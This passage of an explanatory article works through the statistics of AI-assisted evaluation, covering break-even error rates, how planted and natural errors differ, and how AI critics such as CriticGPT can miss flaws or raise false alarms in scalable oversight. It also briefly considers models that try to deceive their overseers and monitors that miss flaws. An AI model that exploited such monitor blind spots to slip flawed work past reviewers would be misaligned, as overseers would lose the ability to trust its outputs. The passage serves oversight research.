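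With all three groups, this is the cleanest way to measure the effect of advice. However, some of the wrong advice will be on cases that the assistant would normally get right, where the loss may differ. An evaluator who is right 97% of the time without advice can lose up to 97 percentage points of accuracy, while one who is right 30% of the time can lose at most 30. If an assistant's real errors are mostly on hard cases, giving wrong advice across all cases could overstate the loss in practice.

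### Planted errors and real ones

To assign wrong advice at random, researchers usually have to write it themselves or have a model write it. These errors may not resemble the ones the assistant makes on its own.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) faced a similar choice when they tested CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for reviewing code. They used two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. The team asked them to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set consisted of ChatGPT's own bugs that an earlier rater had noticed. All of these bugs are in the code under review, not in the critic's advice. But when the critic misses one, the evaluator is working with an assistant that is wrong, and the researchers know the right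 answer.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than the natural ones, but they did not represent the mistakes ChatGPT naturally makes. McAleese and colleagues point out that a person had already caught each natural bug once. Natural errors therefore have a selection problem, because researchers can study only those that somebody noticed, and the unnoticed ones are a greater concern for oversight.

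McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs partly because many ordinary answers contain no severe problem and contractors may not notice what a critique has missed. Planting errors also saves a lot of effort, because an assistant that is wrong on 10% of cases makes only about 100 errors in 1,000 cases, whereas researchers can plant errors in as many cases as they like.

Another option is to use the assistant's own mistakes but include more of them than would normally occur. Harada and colleagues did this with a set of lists in which half were wrong. Researchers can then estimate people's overall accuracy in normal use by weighting their accuracy with correct lists and with wrong lists by how often the assistant usually produces each. This works only if people respond to a wrong list in the same way when wrong lists are rare.

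Jain and colleagues got a similar concentration of errors by focusing on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 111 of these (about 40%), compared with about 236 of the full set of 1,918 (12.3%). More than half of its errors were therefore on sentences where its confidence was higher, and an analysis of the 280 sentences can't show how raters respond to those errors.

An assistant's own errors are better evidence than planted ones of how much harm the assistant will do in use. Planted errors are good enough for testing whether wrong advice can mislead people, or whether one way of presenting it misleads them more than another.

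### Ready-made flaws for oversight studies

Researchers need reference answers to identify either kind of error, and these are hard to produce when the work under review is long and technical. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) released five data sets of detailed solutions and arguments that experts or the researchers themselves had checked.

| Data set | Size | Source of the flaws |
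|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mainly mathematics and science) | 95 questions | GPT-4 added errors to expert solutions, and the researchers reviewed them |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 319 questions, 222 with reliable labels | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language) | 452 arguments on 113 questions | Mistakes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made when arguing for each answer |
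| GPQA Diamond Plus (advanced science) | 191 questions | GPT-4 wrote misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Python650 (programming) | 648 problems | GPT-4 added a bug to about half of the programs |

CELS and Python650 are well suited to comparing right and wrong advice on the same case. CELS has arguments for both answers to every question. For each program, Python650 has one argument that it works and another that it doesn't. A researcher could show the same program to three groups of evaluators, giving one group the right argument, another the wrong argument and the third no argument. The program would stand in for the overseen model's output, and the argument would stand in for the assistant's advice.

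The researcher would have to select the arguments carefully. In Python650, experts found problems with 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. An evaluator who rejected one of those 323 might have noticed a real fault in the reasoning, so it would be unfair to count the rejection as a failure to accept good advice.

Labels that describe the flaw also let researchers check whether evaluators rejected bad work for the right reason. Human experts correctly judged 92.2% of the Python arguments, but their explanation of the flaw matched the reference only 59.6% of the time. Recchia and colleagues note that people may describe the same error differently, so the real gap between these figures is probably smaller. Still, an evaluator could reach the correct verdict by a lucky guess when the assistant is wrong, and researchers who record only verdicts would not detect this.

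The team's work on the medical questions also suggests that what evaluators know about the assistant matters. Clinicians reviewed the first 149 questions without knowing that the researchers had picked ones GPT-4 found difficult. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told them that GPT-4 got only 20% right. One clinician reviewed every question. After the warning, that clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The clinicians who shared the second review showed no significant change. This was not a randomised test, and the later questions may have been different, but such a warning could plausibly change how much people defer to the assistant.

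Recchia and colleagues caution that the flaws in their study materials may not resemble those a model would produce if it were trying to deceive its overseers. The solutions and arguments also come from older models, and current systems may make subtler mistakes.

### Why 100 items may be too few

Researchers can estimate the conditional loss only from items the assistant gets wrong. If a study has 100 items and the assistant is wrong on 10% of them, the study has ten such items, however many people take part.

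Suppose 30 evaluators judge those ten items, and half of their 300 judgements are correct. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about six points either way. But some items fool nearly everyone and others fool hardly anyone. If the share of people who get an item right has a standard deviation of 30 points across items, the margin is about 19 points. Raising the number of evaluators from 30 to 100 still leaves it at about 19. Ignoring differences in skill between evaluators, the reason is that:

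**variance of average accuracy = variance between items ÷ number of items + variance within items ÷ number of judgements**

Adding evaluators reduces only the last term. Psychologists have the same problem when they want results to hold beyond the particular items, such as words or pictures, that they used. *Power contours* (2019) explains that the number of items limits a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, even with unlimited participants. In simulations of an online language experiment, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) found power below 60% with 20 items and 96 participants, but above 80% with 90 items and 45 participants. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) also warns that if an analysis ignores variation between items, its false-positive rate can climb as high as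 100% as researchers add participants.

Using the same items in both arms helps because an item's difficulty largely cancels out when researchers subtract one arm's results from the other's. The estimate of *l* then depends on how much the effect of wrong advice varies from item to item. Ten items may still be too few to measure that variation well.

Researchers can include this variation in their margin of error with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the study's own data. To resample by item, they draw ten items at random from the ten assistant-wrong ones, allowing repeats, and keep every judgement of each drawn item from both arms. They calculate the loss from this new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the loss. To resample by evaluator, they draw people instead and keep all of each person's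 judgements. Drawing both items and people accounts for both sources of variation, as does a regression with random effects for items and evaluators.

The width of a bootstrap interval can depend on whether researchers resample whole items or individual judgements. Xu and colleagues collected 228 unassisted judgements of 76 items that the assistant got wrong, three per item, and reported a bootstrap interval of 14.5% to 24.6% for accuracy. That is almost exactly the interval that 228 independent judgements would produce, so the resampling probably did not keep the three judgements of each item together. If people tend to agree about an item, the real uncertainty is greater. Readers can check this only because the team reported the numbers of items and judgements separately.

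Recchia and colleagues did resample in groups, because many of their sentences came from the same question. Experts correctly identified the fault in 58.7% of 196 flawed sentences about law, which came from only ten questions. The bootstrap interval, from 48.1% to 69.3%, is about one and a half times as wide as it would be if the sentences were independent. For 98 flawed Lojban sentences from 20 arguments, the interval was 84.8% to 88.6%, which is suspiciously narrow at less than a third of the width expected for independent sentences. Bootstraps are unreliable when there are few groups to draw from, so they can't provide a trustworthy interval for a study with only a handful of items on which the assistant was wrong.

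### What a study should report

- The number of assistant-right and assistant-wrong items, and how the researchers chose them.
- Accuracy with and without the assistant in each group, as counts as well as percentages.
- The conditional gain and loss, with intervals that allow for variation between items and between evaluators.
- The numbers of items, evaluators and judgements, listed separately.
- Whether the errors were planted or the assistant's own, and how often the assistant is wrong in normal use.
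- What evaluators knew about the assistant's accuracy, and whether they gave an answer before seeing its advice.

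## At what error rate does assistance stop paying?

Once a study has measured the conditional gain, *g*, and the conditional loss, *l*, a hospital or an AI laboratory still needs to know how often the assistant is wrong to decide whether its evaluators should use it.

### Compared with working alone

Assistance changes overall accuracy by the weighted gain minus the weighted loss:

**net effect = (1 − p) × g − p × l**

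The net effect is zero when (1 − p) × g equals p × l. Solving for *p* gives the *break-even error rate*, p\*:

**p\* = g / (g + l)**

Assisted evaluators are more accurate overall than unassisted ones below the break-even error rate and less accurate above it. In the invented example, where the gain *g* is 15 points and the loss *l* is 30, the break-even rate is 15/(15 + 30), or 33%. This rate depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so a gain of 1.5 points and a loss of 3 would also give 33%, although using the assistant would then have little effect on accuracy.

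Some assistants have no break-even error rate. If assistance raises evaluators' accuracy both when the assistant is right and when it is wrong, it improves overall accuracy at any error rate. Xu and colleagues estimate rises of 17.4 and 5.3 points respectively, for which the formula gives an impossible error rate of 144%. If assistance lowers accuracy in both groups, it lowers overall accuracy at any error rate. In one odd case, evaluators do worse when the assistant is right and better when it is wrong, perhaps because they distrust it. The formula then gives a plausible break-even rate, but assistance improves overall accuracy only above that rate.

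The break-even rate also depends on how good the evaluators are on their own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten data sets on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. In their model, people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it and sometimes switch when it disagrees. The gain in accuracy is the share of answers people would get wrong alone, multiplied by how often they switch to right advice. The loss is the share they would get right alone, multiplied by how often they switch to wrong advice.

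In the data, people switched to right advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. At those rates, an evaluator who is right 60% of the time alone breaks even when the assistant is wrong 53% of the time, while one who is right 90% of the time alone breaks even when it is wrong 16% of the time. The better evaluator has fewer mistakes for the assistant to correct and more right answers to lose. Skilled evaluators can therefore tolerate fewer errors from an assistant, unless they are also better at rejecting them.

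Aviation psychologists have a rule of thumb that assistance stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70%, an error rate of 30%. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) cites earlier work for this figure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives a range of 70% to 75%.

A single error-rate threshold can mislead because the effect of unreliable assistance can depend on how busy the user is. In an experiment by Wickens and colleagues, student pilots flew a simulated drone while watching its gauges for system failures. When they were busy, they detected 92% of failures without any alerts. With alerts that were only 60% reliable, they detected 58% if the alerts mostly missed failures and 42% if they mostly raised false alarms. When the pilots were not busy, they detected every failure in all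 conditions, and did so faster with alerts.

### Compared with accepting every verdict

An organisation could also drop the evaluator and accept everything the assistant says. Its accuracy would then be 1 − p, the *deference baseline*. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that as people rely more on an AI, their accuracy approaches the AI's own.

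Let *a* be assisted accuracy on the cases the assistant gets right, and *w* assisted accuracy on those it gets wrong. Assisted evaluators beat the baseline when the errors they catch, p × w, outnumber the right verdicts they overturn, (1 − p) × (1 − a). This happens when:

**p > (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + w)**

In the example, *a* is 90% and *w* is 35%, so this *deference threshold* is 10/45, or 22%.

| Assistant error rate | Evaluator alone | Evaluator with assistant | Assistant alone | Most accurate |
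|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.0% | 84.5% | 90.0% | Assistant alone |
| 28% | 72.2% | 74.6% | 72.0% | Evaluator with assistant |
| 40% | 71.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | Evaluator alone |

Assisted evaluators are the most accurate of the three only when the assistant's error rate is between 22% and 33%, and even then they lead the next best option by at most about 2.5 points.

With some assistants, there is no range of error rates in which the evaluator and assistant together do better than both the evaluator alone and the assistant alone. Such a range exists only if help reduces wrongly overturned verdicts by a larger proportion than it reduces caught errors. In the example, help cuts the share of right verdicts the evaluator overturns from 25% to 10%, a 60% reduction, and the share of errors caught from 65% to 35%, a 46% reduction. If the share of errors caught had fallen to 25%, the break-even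 rate would have been 27% and the deference threshold 29%, leaving no such range.

Researchers call it *complementarity* when a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a threshold for complementarity based on how strongly the person's errors correlate with the AI's.

People do not naturally stop relying on an assistant at the right point. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on automated alerts, people helped by highly reliable automation do better than they would alone but worse than if they had relied on it completely. When reliability drops below about 75%, they may keep relying on it even though they would do better to ignore it.

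### When some errors cost more

So far, every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that an error on an assistant-wrong case does *c* times as much harm as one on an assistant-right case. The loss then counts *c* times as much, and the break-even rate becomes:

**p\* = g / (g + c × l)**

If *c* is 10, the break-even rate in the example drops from 33% to 4.8% (15/315). The deference threshold also drops, to 2.8%, because *w* in that formula has to be multiplied by *c* too.

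Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse the ranking. At an assistant error rate of 10%, the assistant alone was the most accurate option and the evaluator alone the least. But if each error on a case the assistant gets right counts as one unit of harm, and each error on a case it gets wrong counts as ten, the assistant alone does 1,000 units of harm over 1,000 cases, the assisted evaluator 740 and the unassisted evaluator 575.

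The break-even error rate moves only when one group of mistakes is worse than the other. On its own, a penalty that applies equally to every mistake doesn't change the rate, because the more accurate option still scores higher. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) uses a penalty of this kind, giving a team one point for each correct decision and subtracting at least one for each wrong one.

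An accuracy study can't determine *c*, because *c* depends on what happens to people after the decision. If screening software wrongly calls a mammogram normal and the radiologist agrees, a woman's cancer may grow for months or years before anyone finds it. A radiologist who overrules the software when it correctly calls a mammogram normal sends a healthy woman for an unnecessary follow-up test. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe planning how to use these tools as balancing benefits to some patients against harm to others. How many unnecessary tests are worth doing to find one cancer earlier is a question about people's welfare, on which reasonable people will disagree.

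The value of *c* also depends on the kind of mistake the assistant makes. If its errors are mostly false alarms, *c* could be less than one, because accepting false alarms leads to unnecessary tests, while overruling correct warnings leads to missed cancers. If the assistant makes both false alarms and misses, each kind of error needs a separate calculation.

It may be easier to start from the known error rate and find the value of *c* at which assistance stops being worthwhile, which is (1 − p) × g / (p × l). In the example, an error rate of 10% gives the earlier factor of 4.5. The people responsible then only have to judge whether the real ratio of harms is above or below that value.

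Berger and colleagues' main recommendation is that a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking ties. Compared with one person working alone, this raised accuracy by 15.9 percentage points on cases the AI got right and lowered it by 17.2 on cases it got wrong. They conclude that the benefits outweigh the harms because the AI was right 77% of the time. That is true if all errors are equally harmful, but not if errors on the cases the AI gets wrong are more than about three times as harmful as errors on the cases it gets right.

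Ordinary AI advice produced smaller changes in the same data. Subtracting the team's published differences gives a gain of about 5.5 points and a loss of about 5.3, so the break-even error rate is 51%. At the AI's actual error rate of 23%, advice would do more harm than good once *c* passed about 3.5.

### Related thresholds in clinical research

The formulas above follow by simple algebra from the definitions of *g*, *l*, *a* and *w*. Clinical researchers have published similar-looking thresholds for different questions.

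Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculates how accurate an AI must be to keep a nurse's errors below a chosen target. For a novice on complex tasks, the AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors under 10%. The estimates of how much people rely on AI come from online workers predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative.

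An AI could meet this target and still make care worse. In the main model, clinicians who ignore the AI are always right, so any imperfect AI does harm and the only question is how much to tolerate. A second version lets clinicians make their own mistakes and assumes that they follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. The AI then breaks even when its error rate equals the clinician's. A nurse who is wrong 5% of the time would become less accurate with an AI that is wrong 11% of the time, even though that AI meets the 10% target.

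*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* looks for a break-even point, but for an AI that removes low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload. Some of the removed mammograms will show cancers that a radiologist would have found. The framework sets the cut-off for removal so that radiologists make up for these missed cancers by finding more in the mammograms they still read. If they found 30% of the cancers they would otherwise miss there, the AI could remove about 36% of the caseload without increasing missed cancers overall. At 70%, it could remove about 53%. The 30% and 70% are assumptions, and the balance counts only missed cancers, so users have to consider false positives separately.

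### Break-even rates from two clinical studies

Rainey and colleagues' radiography study and Harada and colleagues' diagnosis trial both measured accuracy with and without the AI, so their results can go directly into the formula. The second row for the diagnosis trial shows the results after correcting an apparent miscount of one answer.

| Study and group | Gain (points) | Loss (points) | Break-even rate |
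|---|---|---|---|
| Radiography, all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% |
| Radiography, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% |
| Radiography, qualified radiographers | 14.7 | 4.3 | 77% |
| Diagnosis, printed counts | 11.4 | 8.0 | 59% |
| Diagnosis, corrected counts | 10.2 | 8.0 | 56% |

Although the radiography AI was wrong on 43% of the examinations, that was below all three of that study's break-even rates, so both students and qualified radiographers became more accurate overall when they used it.

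The deference threshold is 46% for students and 35% for qualified radiographers. The AI's error rate fell between the two, so assisted radiographers were more accurate than the AI alone, but assisted students were not. This is consistent with the reported accuracies of 54.3% for assisted students, 57.1% for the AI alone and 64.9% for assisted radiographers.

The radiographers were answering a yes-or-no question, so anyone with an AI that was wrong more than half the time could do better by reversing its answers. For such questions, a break-even rate above 50% means that assistance is worthwhile at any error rate a usable assistant would have, provided all errors count equally. A break-even rate of 74% is therefore no reason for a hospital to accept an AI that is wrong 70% of the time. At *c* = 10, the break-even rate for all participants would drop from 74% to 22%.

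The diagnosis trial has no simple baseline for how well physicians would have done by deferring to the assistant, because they could write down only three diagnoses and its list had ten.

The radiography figure also depends on how the answers are averaged. The 74% break-even rate comes from percentages that Rainey and colleagues averaged across examinations. Using the counts of correct decisions in their table lowers the rate to 59%. But the table lists 225 unaided decisions on examinations the AI got wrong, while the figures for students and qualified radiographers add up to 255. If 225 is a misprint for 255, the rate rises to 90%. Because the loss is so small, modest changes in it change the break-even rate a lot.

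### An interval for a ratio

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The break-even rate is a ratio of two estimates, so it does not have a simple margin of error that is the same in both directions. A reliable way to find its interval is to go back to the net effect:

1. Choose a possible assistant error rate and calculate the net effect at that rate.
2. Calculate a 95% interval for that net effect.
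3. Repeat for every error rate from 0% to 100%, and keep the rates at which the interval includes zero.

The rates that remain are the interval for the break-even rate. Statisticians know this as Fieller's method. If the estimates of gain and loss are independent, the standard error needed in the second step is:

**standard error of net effect = √[(1 − p)² × SE(g)² + p² × SE(l)²]**

Suppose the 15-point gain in the invented example has a standard error of 3 points, and the 30-point loss has a larger standard error of 8 points because the assistant was wrong on fewer cases. The break-even rate is still 33%, but its interval runs from 21% to 53%. The interval extends further above 33% than below it because the data are consistent with a much smaller loss.

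For the radiography study, a rough calculation that treats all answers as independent puts the break-even error rate at about 35% or higher, with no upper limit. The data are consistent with no loss from wrong advice, in which case help would do more good than harm at any error rate. For the diagnosis trial, the same calculation allows a break-even rate anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the trial found no significant gain or loss. The estimate of 56% to 59% is therefore almost no guide to whether a hospital should use the lists. Allowing for variation between cases would probably widen both intervals.

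The same evaluators usually judge both groups of cases, so the two estimates may not be independent. A bootstrap that resamples evaluators and items can account for this, and researchers should use it to calculate an interval for the net effect at each error rate. If they bootstrap the break-even ratio instead, some resamples will have a negative loss or a total close to zero, which produces impossible rates such as 144%. Discarding those resamples would hide the possibility that no break-even rate exists.

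Someone who already knows the assistant's error rate needs only the net effect at that rate. With the standard errors above and an error rate of 10%, the invented assistant raises accuracy by between 5 and 16 points, which is a clear benefit even though the break-even rate is uncertain.

### From a study full of errors to everyday use

Half of the lists that Harada and colleagues used were wrong, so their overall result, a difference of about one point, applies only to an AI that is wrong half the time. Reweighting the four conditional accuracies gives an estimate of the difference at any other error rate.

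Suppose the lists in use lacked the diagnosis in 20% of cases. Physicians with the lists would then be correct in 73.4% of cases (0.8 × 84.1% + 0.2 × 30.7%), and physicians without them in 65.9% (0.8 × 72.7% + 0.2 × 38.6%). The benefit rises to 7.5 points, but its rough interval still runs from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 17.5.

Reweighting also assumes that each group contains the same mix of cases in use as in the study, so it can go wrong even if people respond to the assistant in the same way at both error rates. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives an invented example for software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. It applies the same weighted average to missed cancers rather than correct decisions.

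| Cancers | Share in trial | Share in use | Software misses | Reader misses when software marks the cancer | Reader misses when software misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Readers miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in use, where difficult cancers are half as common. The software's error rate also falls, from 13.8% to 10.4%, but this accounts for only about a third of the improvement. Combining the new error rate with readers' average accuracy in the trial, measured separately for cancers the software marks and cancers it misses, predicts that readers will miss 22.1%. This prediction is too high because readers also do better in both groups when fewer cancers are difficult.

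Strigini and colleagues therefore divide cases by difficulty before applying the weights. This also shows that a better assistant would help most with difficult cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth would lower the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%.

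Dividing the cases also leaves fewer of the assistant's errors in each group. In the NHS breast-screening study, the AI missed 14 cancers, so splitting them evenly by difficulty would leave seven in each group, too few to estimate the loss precisely in either.

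## What counts as a wrong assistant when the task is to check another AI?

A radiologist and screening software judge the same scan, and the software is wrong when its result differs from the biopsy. In AI oversight, the evaluator and the assistant judge another AI's output, which may itself be wrong. "The AI was wrong" could then mean that the output contains an error or that the assistant misjudged it.

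### Two arrangements

Sometimes the overseen model is also the assistant. It answers a question, explains its answer and responds to the evaluator's queries. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested this arrangement by having people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. If the model stands by its answer, the assistant is wrong exactly when the output is wrong. The clinical split then applies unchanged, and the assistant error rate *p* is the overseen model's error rate. But the evaluator also gets bad advice on every flawed output.

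In the other arrangement, a separate critic or fact-checker comments on the output, as the fact-checking AI built by Jain and colleagues did with sentences from Gemini. "Separate" refers to the role rather than the model. OpenAI's code reviewer shares an underlying model with the code generator, but it gives its own verdict on the code, so it belongs here. There are now four possibilities:

| | Assistant right about the output | Assistant wrong about the output |
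|---|---|---|
| **Output sound** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **Output flawed** | Flaw found | Missed flaw |

An AI critic can accept a flawed solution or reject a correct one. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system in which one component writes solutions to open mathematical problems and another criticises them. On one problem, a critic accepted a solution that human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical claim that the cited references did not prove. On another, the critic rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees considered it correct and in need of only minor revisions.

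The two failures have different consequences. A missed flaw can let a bad output into use or, if the evaluator's judgement feeds into training, reward the model for producing it. A false alarm takes time to check and may lead the evaluator to throw away good work, but it gives them at least a specific claim to test.

Trębacz and colleagues propose that OpenAI's code reviewer should comment only when the expected saving from a correct comment exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug saves ten hours, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 14% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only two hours, the threshold rises to 50%.

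The formula leaves out the effect of a clean review on engineers. If they then read the code less carefully, a missed flaw may do more damage than if the reviewer had never checked it. The right balance between missed flaws and false alarms also depends on the use. The OpenAI team wants its deployed reviewer to avoid false alarms, but for automatic checks during training it prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms.

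### 95% accurate, but missing four flaws in ten

Suppose that 10% of an overseen model's outputs are flawed, and that a critic misses 40% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones.

| Outputs | Number | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Assistant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 891 | 9 | 1% |
| Flawed | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 4.9% |

The critic is 95% accurate overall, but approving everything would be 90% accurate. Evaluators would find the critic reliable in daily use, because 96% of the outputs it passes are sound and 87% of those it flags are flawed. They could not tell from either of these two figures that it misses four in ten flaws.

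The overall error rate is another weighted average, where *f* is the share of outputs that are flawed:

**p = (1 − f) × false-alarm rate + f × miss rate**

The rate therefore depends on the overseen model as well as the critic. If the overseen model improves until only 1% of its outputs are flawed, *p* falls from 4.9% to 1.4%, even though the critic still misses 40% of flaws.

The break-even calculation can therefore give one answer for all outputs and another for flawed outputs. The earlier invented example had a gain of 15 points and a loss of 30, which gave a break-even error rate of 33%. If the same gain and loss apply to sound and flawed outputs, the critic's overall error rate of 4.9% is far below break-even, and its help raises overall accuracy by 12.8 points. But among flawed outputs the critic's error rate is 40%, which is above break-even. Its help there adds 9 points (60% of 15)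 and removes 12 (40% of 30), so evaluators catch three fewer flaws per hundred than they would alone. Readers who saw only the overall *p* would recommend a critic that makes people worse at finding flaws, so studies should also report *p* among flawed outputs.

Real models can be this lopsided. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 language models would notice false or contradictory premises in users' requests for recommendations. The models wrongly objected to only 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) but noticed the problem in just 2,176 of 4,400 flawed ones (49%). Because half the requests were flawed, their overall accuracy was 74%. With the same error rates, it would have been 94% if only a tenth had been flawed. The models were checking people's requests, but the same arithmetic applies to checking AI outputs.

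*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a model trained to criticise its own answers to mathematics problems. An early version correctly judged 98.8% of its right answers but only 11.4% of its wrong ones. The paper reports that about 29% of the answers were wrong, so the model's overall accuracy in judging them would be about 73%, barely better than the 71% it would get by approving every answer.

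### When the assistant is partly right

The four cells fit an assistant that gives one verdict, but much of the help in oversight is more complicated. McAleese and colleagues faced this problem when they evaluated OpenAI's CriticGPT in 2024. They compared two imagined critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains only two minor quibbles. The first is probably more useful despite its false claim.

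If researchers sort cases by verdict, a critique that reports one real flaw and one invented flaw counts as right, because the program is flawed. An evaluator who rejects the program because of the invented flaw also counts as right, even though the real bug may remain after the revision. It would be better to treat each claim as a separate case. For each known flaw, researchers can record whether the critic mentioned it and whether the evaluator found it. For each invented flaw, they can record whether the evaluator accepted it.

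*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) uses a related method, in which language models take good human critiques of video captions and spoil one property at a time: accuracy, completeness or advice on how to fix the caption. Showing evaluators these altered critiques could reveal whether invented flaws or omitted ones do more harm.

A fact-checker can also find **correct evidence but draw the wrong conclusion**. Suppose Gemini writes that a bridge opened in 1923, and the fact-checker quotes a reliable source that gives 1932 but still rates the sentence accurate. A rater who reads the quotation has enough information to catch the mistake. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by the fact-checker's overall verdict, even for raters who saw the evidence but not the verdict. They acknowledge that some of the evidence on "incorrect" sentences may have been valid, and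 that sorting by whether each piece of information was correct would measure over-reliance more accurately.

When an AI gives **two candidate answers** and only the second is right, it is also unclear whether the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people two suggested answers. In their statistical analysis, they counted the AI as wrong if its main answer was wrong, but in their qualitative analysis, they counted its suggestions as inaccurate only if neither was right.

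The choice affects how to read their results. On questions where the main answer was wrong, participants adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time, and 22% of those answers were correct. When they were correct, the right answer must usually have been one of the two on the screen. These cases account for more than half of all the correct answers participants gave on these questions, so much of the apparent success at overcoming AI errors was probably people choosing a better suggestion from the same AI. On some other questions, people failed to adopt the right suggestion, often when it came second, and the researchers suggest that people may fix on the first answer. Separate results for questions where the first answer was right, only the second was right, or neither was right would show both effects.

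Some critiques are right about where a problem is but wrong about how serious it is. When the *ProofCouncil* researchers gave the faulty proof to another model, GPT-5.5-Pro, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It described the missing piece as substantial only after it was given a human solution. The first recommendation was wrong, but a mathematician could have used the critique to find the gap. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice flawed inputs, handles such cases with a three-point scale. A diagnosis scores two if it identifies the root cause, one if it is relevant but misses the root cause, and zero if it is unrelated.

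### Flaws found and flaws invented

OpenAI's work on critics predates CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques, mostly of summaries. According to Recchia and colleagues, evaluators who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than they did unaided. That figure doesn't measure how often a critique led someone to reject a good summary.

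McAleese and colleagues had raters score each critique on whether it covered all the serious problems, caught a particular known bug, and contained invented bugs or nitpicks. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial complaint.

The team could adjust this balance without retraining the model. They generated many candidate critiques of each program and scored them with a model trained to predict human ratings, then added a bonus for each passage a critique commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which covered more of the serious problems but also made more spurious claims. They did not know which balance would be best for training, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model again at each setting.

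CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims than it did. Jain and colleagues say the human-AI team failed to outperform the AI, while McAleese and colleagues say the team moved beyond what the model could do alone. Both descriptions are defensible, because the contractors didn't measurably increase the number of bugs found but did remove some of the false claims.

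The contractors' edits to the drafts fit this result. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms, but it can't catch flaws that CriticGPT missed. The contractors may have had little to add, since CriticGPT usually found more flaws than they did, but over-reliance would produce the same pattern.

In later work, Trębacz and colleagues explain that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. Their reviewer can search a whole code repository and run the code, which allowed it to find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Developers can still tell it to report only the problems it is most certain about, or as many as possible.

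Some researchers now report both kinds of error for other critics. *PRISM* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. Reviewer2 found 64% of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviewers. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invented, compared with about 16% for another system, CycleReviewer.

Other researchers have removed the human evaluator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a smaller model's critiques helped a larger model revise its answers to competition mathematics problems, raising its single-attempt accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%. This result shows that a weak critic can help a stronger model, but not whether its critiques would help or mislead a person.

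### Where the right answer comes from

Researchers can fill in the four cells only if they know which outputs are flawed. They can ask experts to judge the outputs. Jain and colleagues had three trained raters check each sentence and used the majority verdict, after discarding any sentence that at least one rater thought needed no assessment. Researchers can also choose a task with a checkable answer, such as taking a multiple-choice exam or writing a program that they can run.

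Oversight matters most where evaluators can't check the answer themselves. *Sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, recreates this situation while keeping a reference answer. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the evaluators but less capable than experts. The evaluators work with the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end.

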